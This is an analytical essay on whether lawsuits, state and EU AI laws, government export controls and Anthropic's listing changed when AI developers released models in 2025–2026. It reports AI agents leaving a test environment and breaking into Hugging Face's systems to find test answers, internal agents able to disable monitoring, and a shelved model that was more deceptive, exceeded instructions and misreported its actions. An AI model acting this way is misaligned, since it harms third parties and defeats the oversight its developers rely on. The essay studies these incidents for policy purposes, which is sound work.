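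Character.AI had already announced, in October 2025, that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a large change for a product popular with teenagers. The company cited press reports and questions from regulators. In the same month, California adopted a law on companion chatbots and senators proposed banning them for minors. The lawsuits had caused much of the publicity, so they may have influenced the company more by alarming legislators than by threatening it with damages.

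Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their allegation, still unproven, is that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement in May 2024, and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that some safety staff felt pressured to finish testing in about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

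Even if the allegation is true, longer testing might have missed the problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and Adam Raine used the chatbot for months. The launch also came before anyone had sued a chatbot company over a suicide, so the allegation is at most evidence of how OpenAI behaved when it had little reason to expect such a lawsuit.

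OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms of service forbid users to ask about suicide. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company responded to the lawsuit by stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, then relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later. OpenAI added parental controls within five weeks of the suit.

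OpenAI had another reason to please officials that autumn, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" and urged the board to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, soon said he was encouraged by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had announced the parental controls a few days before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them, though it may explain why the company continued with them.

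Customers affected GPT-4o's availability faster than the Raines' lawsuit did. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model excessively flattering, within days of users complaining. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it. After the Raines sued, OpenAI changed features of ChatGPT but kept offering GPT-4o in it for almost six months, until February 2026.

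It is unclear whether the changes prevented any deaths. The parents of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at the age of 15, allege that ChatGPT knew his age and alerted nobody in the 23 days after he asked it about suicide, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). One case cannot show whether such deaths have become rarer. To find out, researchers would need OpenAI's figures for the number of dangerous conversations per million users before and after each change. The company announced further protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026.

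Most of the litigation is at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Six months later the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In April OpenAI tried and failed to stop a separate federal suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut. Families have kept filing new cases.

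States have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, claiming negligence and strict liability, among other things, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to the complaint published by the Florida Attorney General's Office. That claim could matter more than its dollar value suggests, because a personal judgment would be harder for an executive to escape than a company's losses, which many executives in Fisman and Wang's study escaped by changing jobs.

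### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. The law requires each developer to follow its own framework but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

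New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

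The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The California figure comes from National Law Review. The last column assumes, as in the testing-time example, that each week of delay costs $5 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 1.4 days |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | 0.005% | 1.4 days |
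| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | 3%, or $600 million | 120 weeks |

A developer that compared only the fine with the cost of delay would break the American laws whenever compliance delayed a release by more than a day and a half. That comparison leaves out possible fines for further violations, lost customers, and the risk that a plaintiff might use the violation as evidence of carelessness. But since only the attorney general can enforce most of SB 53, a developer that stays on good terms with that office faces less risk.

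The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The California and New York laws don't let officials block a release. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws up to June 2026, finds that the stricter state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The laws that passed were therefore the least likely to change what companies do, and a weak effect from them would be little evidence of how a stricter law would work.

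### Compliance beyond published documents

AI companies have responded to these laws most clearly by producing more documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

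In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" in California and Europe. The company said that its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, and that some of its internal practice went further than the law (OpenAI (2026)). If so, the laws mainly led OpenAI to describe what it was already doing. That can still be useful, because a company can't drop a published practice unnoticed.

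An early dispute concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 gives developers a reason to write ambiguous frameworks, because violations of vague commitments are harder to prove.

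The Midas Project concludes more broadly that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). However, it looks for broken promises, so it would miss a commitment that quietly delayed a release.

SB 53's supporters measure its success differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can improve later laws. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which gives officials information the public does not have. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts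 a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In 2024 it had opposed the state's attempt to regulate frontier models. The breach may have changed its mind, but it also had a commercial reason, since it was paying for such monitoring itself and a law would impose the same cost on its rivals.

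### Government access before release

President Trump's administration has mostly preferred voluntary measures, according to a PYMNTS summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

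A licence normally requires a company to get permission first, on published conditions, and penalises it for going ahead without permission. The June order formally does none of this. But developers now know that the government can take their products off the market for 19 days, so they have good reason to treat its voluntary requests as instructions. There are still no published conditions, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

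That secrecy makes it hard to judge the effect on safety. Developers could run the required tests early and fix what they found if they knew what those tests were, but if they know only that officials may object, they may lobby instead. Outsiders also have reason to ask whether safety was the only motive for acting against Anthropic, given the dispute with the Pentagon over Claude. An unpublished standard makes it easier for officials to favour companies with friends in government and treat others harshly.

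Access to models before release would also leave some dangers undetected. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and American developers have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse part of the change.

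A company known for caution withdrew a promise and gave competition as its reason, which is a strong example for supporters of common rules. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the change. The law allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

A company can change its promises without changing its conduct, though. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in November, after it had dropped the commitment. Companies can pause without having promised to, and they can also keep a promise because they never reach the point where it applies. Researchers who count commitments may therefore learn little about release dates.

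### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models when a group of AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They were looking for the test answers, and they reached five sets of customer data. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

OpenAI later published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). These warnings weaken the argument that reasonable care could not have prevented the breach, and they would help a plaintiff prove negligence. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them months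 later (Mondaq), so they could not have sued before then.

OpenAI first responded to the breach before anyone had sued over it. It immediately stopped some of its research models from running code or using the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. These changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

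OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It did not mention a law, but TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down just over a week before the announcement. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general had also demanded answers from OpenAI that month. These pressures came too late to explain the first restrictions, though they may have affected how long the slowdown lasted and how publicly OpenAI described it.

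On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face, asking a California court to order the company to change its practices. Hugging Face, the direct victim, is not a plaintiff. The group says the breach harmed the group by diverting its staff from other work, and OpenAI calls the case "without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

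On 16 November California itself sued OpenAI. Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and blamed it on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and broke the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

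The state wants $2,500 per violation, so the total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 80 incidents Bonta mentions, the penalty would be $200,000. If it counted each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, and to monitor its models and secure its test environments under a court order. Such an order would work like oversight, because a judge could punish the company for a lapse before it harmed anyone.

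California had a lot to lose by suing. AI companies brought the state $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Chinese provinces that profited from coal mines supervised them badly. California also benefits financially from its AI companies, but its voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget, and this independence may have made it easier to sue.

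California's investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had made only 27 of them public (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). The state says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions.

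Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its reports that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Sceptics of liability predicted that using disclosures this way would discourage companies from publishing them. If OpenAI and its rivals publish fewer such reports in 2027 than in 2026, while outside testers find just as many faults, the sceptics will have been right. If California punished OpenAI only for what it had hidden, companies would have less reason to stop publishing.

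### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because in tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

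The decision is better evidence than most company statements because it concerned a particular product with a planned launch date and specific test results. OpenAI also announced it at an inconvenient time, the day before its yearly developer conference, where it usually shows new products. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay was probably a few weeks, although users never got the shelved version.

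No known statute required OpenAI to hold the model back, but the company was under heavy legal and political pressure. Bonta had opened a formal investigation that month, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after the announcement (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Releasing a model that had just failed its safety tests would have given the state's lawyers useful evidence against the company. Commercial reasons may have mattered too, since businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

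When California and Delaware cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the company signed a binding agreement to keep a committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Delaware's attorney general said at the time that the committee could halt a release. OpenAI has not said that the committee did so in this case. The agreement still gives people who do not run the product business the authority to stop a launch, which the laws of California and New York do not.

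OpenAI now expects such delays to continue. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It has added a safety review at each stage and wants stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A listed American company must publish accounts every quarter, describe the main risks to its business, and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Shareholders can sue if the company misleads them about safety.

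These rules are meant to protect investors rather than the public. The cybersecurity rule covers threats to a company's own systems and information, so a company whose model broke into someone else's network might not have to report it unless the break-in was serious enough to affect its business. Risk warnings also protect the company that gives them. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow it down, which made it harder for them to sue if that happens.

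Anthropic's share price could matter more than any fine. A 1% fall from the first day's closing value would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, 17,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. If investors expect a serious incident to cost the company customers, the listing gives its managers a strong reason to prevent one. But investors may also sell when a rival releases a better model first, so delay could lower the share price just as much. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December, so investors do not yet agree on what the company is worth.

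Research on other industries suggests that pressure from investors can harm safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates at listed American companies were 5% to 15% higher when companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than when they missed them or beat them easily. This suggests that some managers cut safety spending or overworked staff to reach a target. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injuries fell after investors bought listed companies and took them private. Both studies concern employees, whose injuries cost the employer money, so the pressure to neglect the safety of people outside the company could be worse.

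Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, so shareholders would find it hard to sue them for delaying a model, though the directors have no duty to delay one. The six-week training delay came in the same month as the listing, so going public did not immediately rule out a costly pause. A better test will come when a model fails its safety checks shortly before the end of a disappointing quarter. Researchers could also check whether Anthropic's release dates start to cluster just before its quarterly results.

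### What moved a release decision

The export-control action is the clearest case of law changing what a developer sold. Anthropic withdrew two models because the government made it do so, but nobody outside the government can say whether the models were any safer when they returned. The action confirms what was already clear, that an authority with power over releases can use it quickly.

OpenAI's response to the July breach is the best evidence of a developer choosing to wait. The company immediately restricted its research, paused training and then withheld a finished model that had failed specific tests. The breach seems to have raised the company's standards, and the people who ran the tests had enough influence to enforce them. Lawsuits and investigations may have strengthened that influence, but the first restrictions came before them. There is better evidence that the chatbot lawsuits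 changed products already on sale than that they delayed launches. SB 53 has mostly changed what companies publish.

A comparison between companies also suggests that SB 53 was not the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, although it rests on only three companies. Both slowed down in the months after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. SB 53 also covers Meta, which should have slowed down too if the law had been the main cause, but in August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up.

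OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty with records it already has. GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The company could list every earlier model that also scored worse than the one before it, and say whether it released each one on time. If it released most of them on time, its standard changed in 2026. If it held them back too, the Astra decision was normal practice that happened to become public. The meeting minutes would show whether anyone mentioned the attorney general.

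Before testing begins on each future release, regulators could ask the developer to file confidentially its planned launch date and the scores needed to pass. The developer would then report the actual date, the results and who made the decision. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audits begin a year later, so developers could start filing now to provide a record from before each change. If a developer improved only its documents, its record would show the same delays and failed tests as before.
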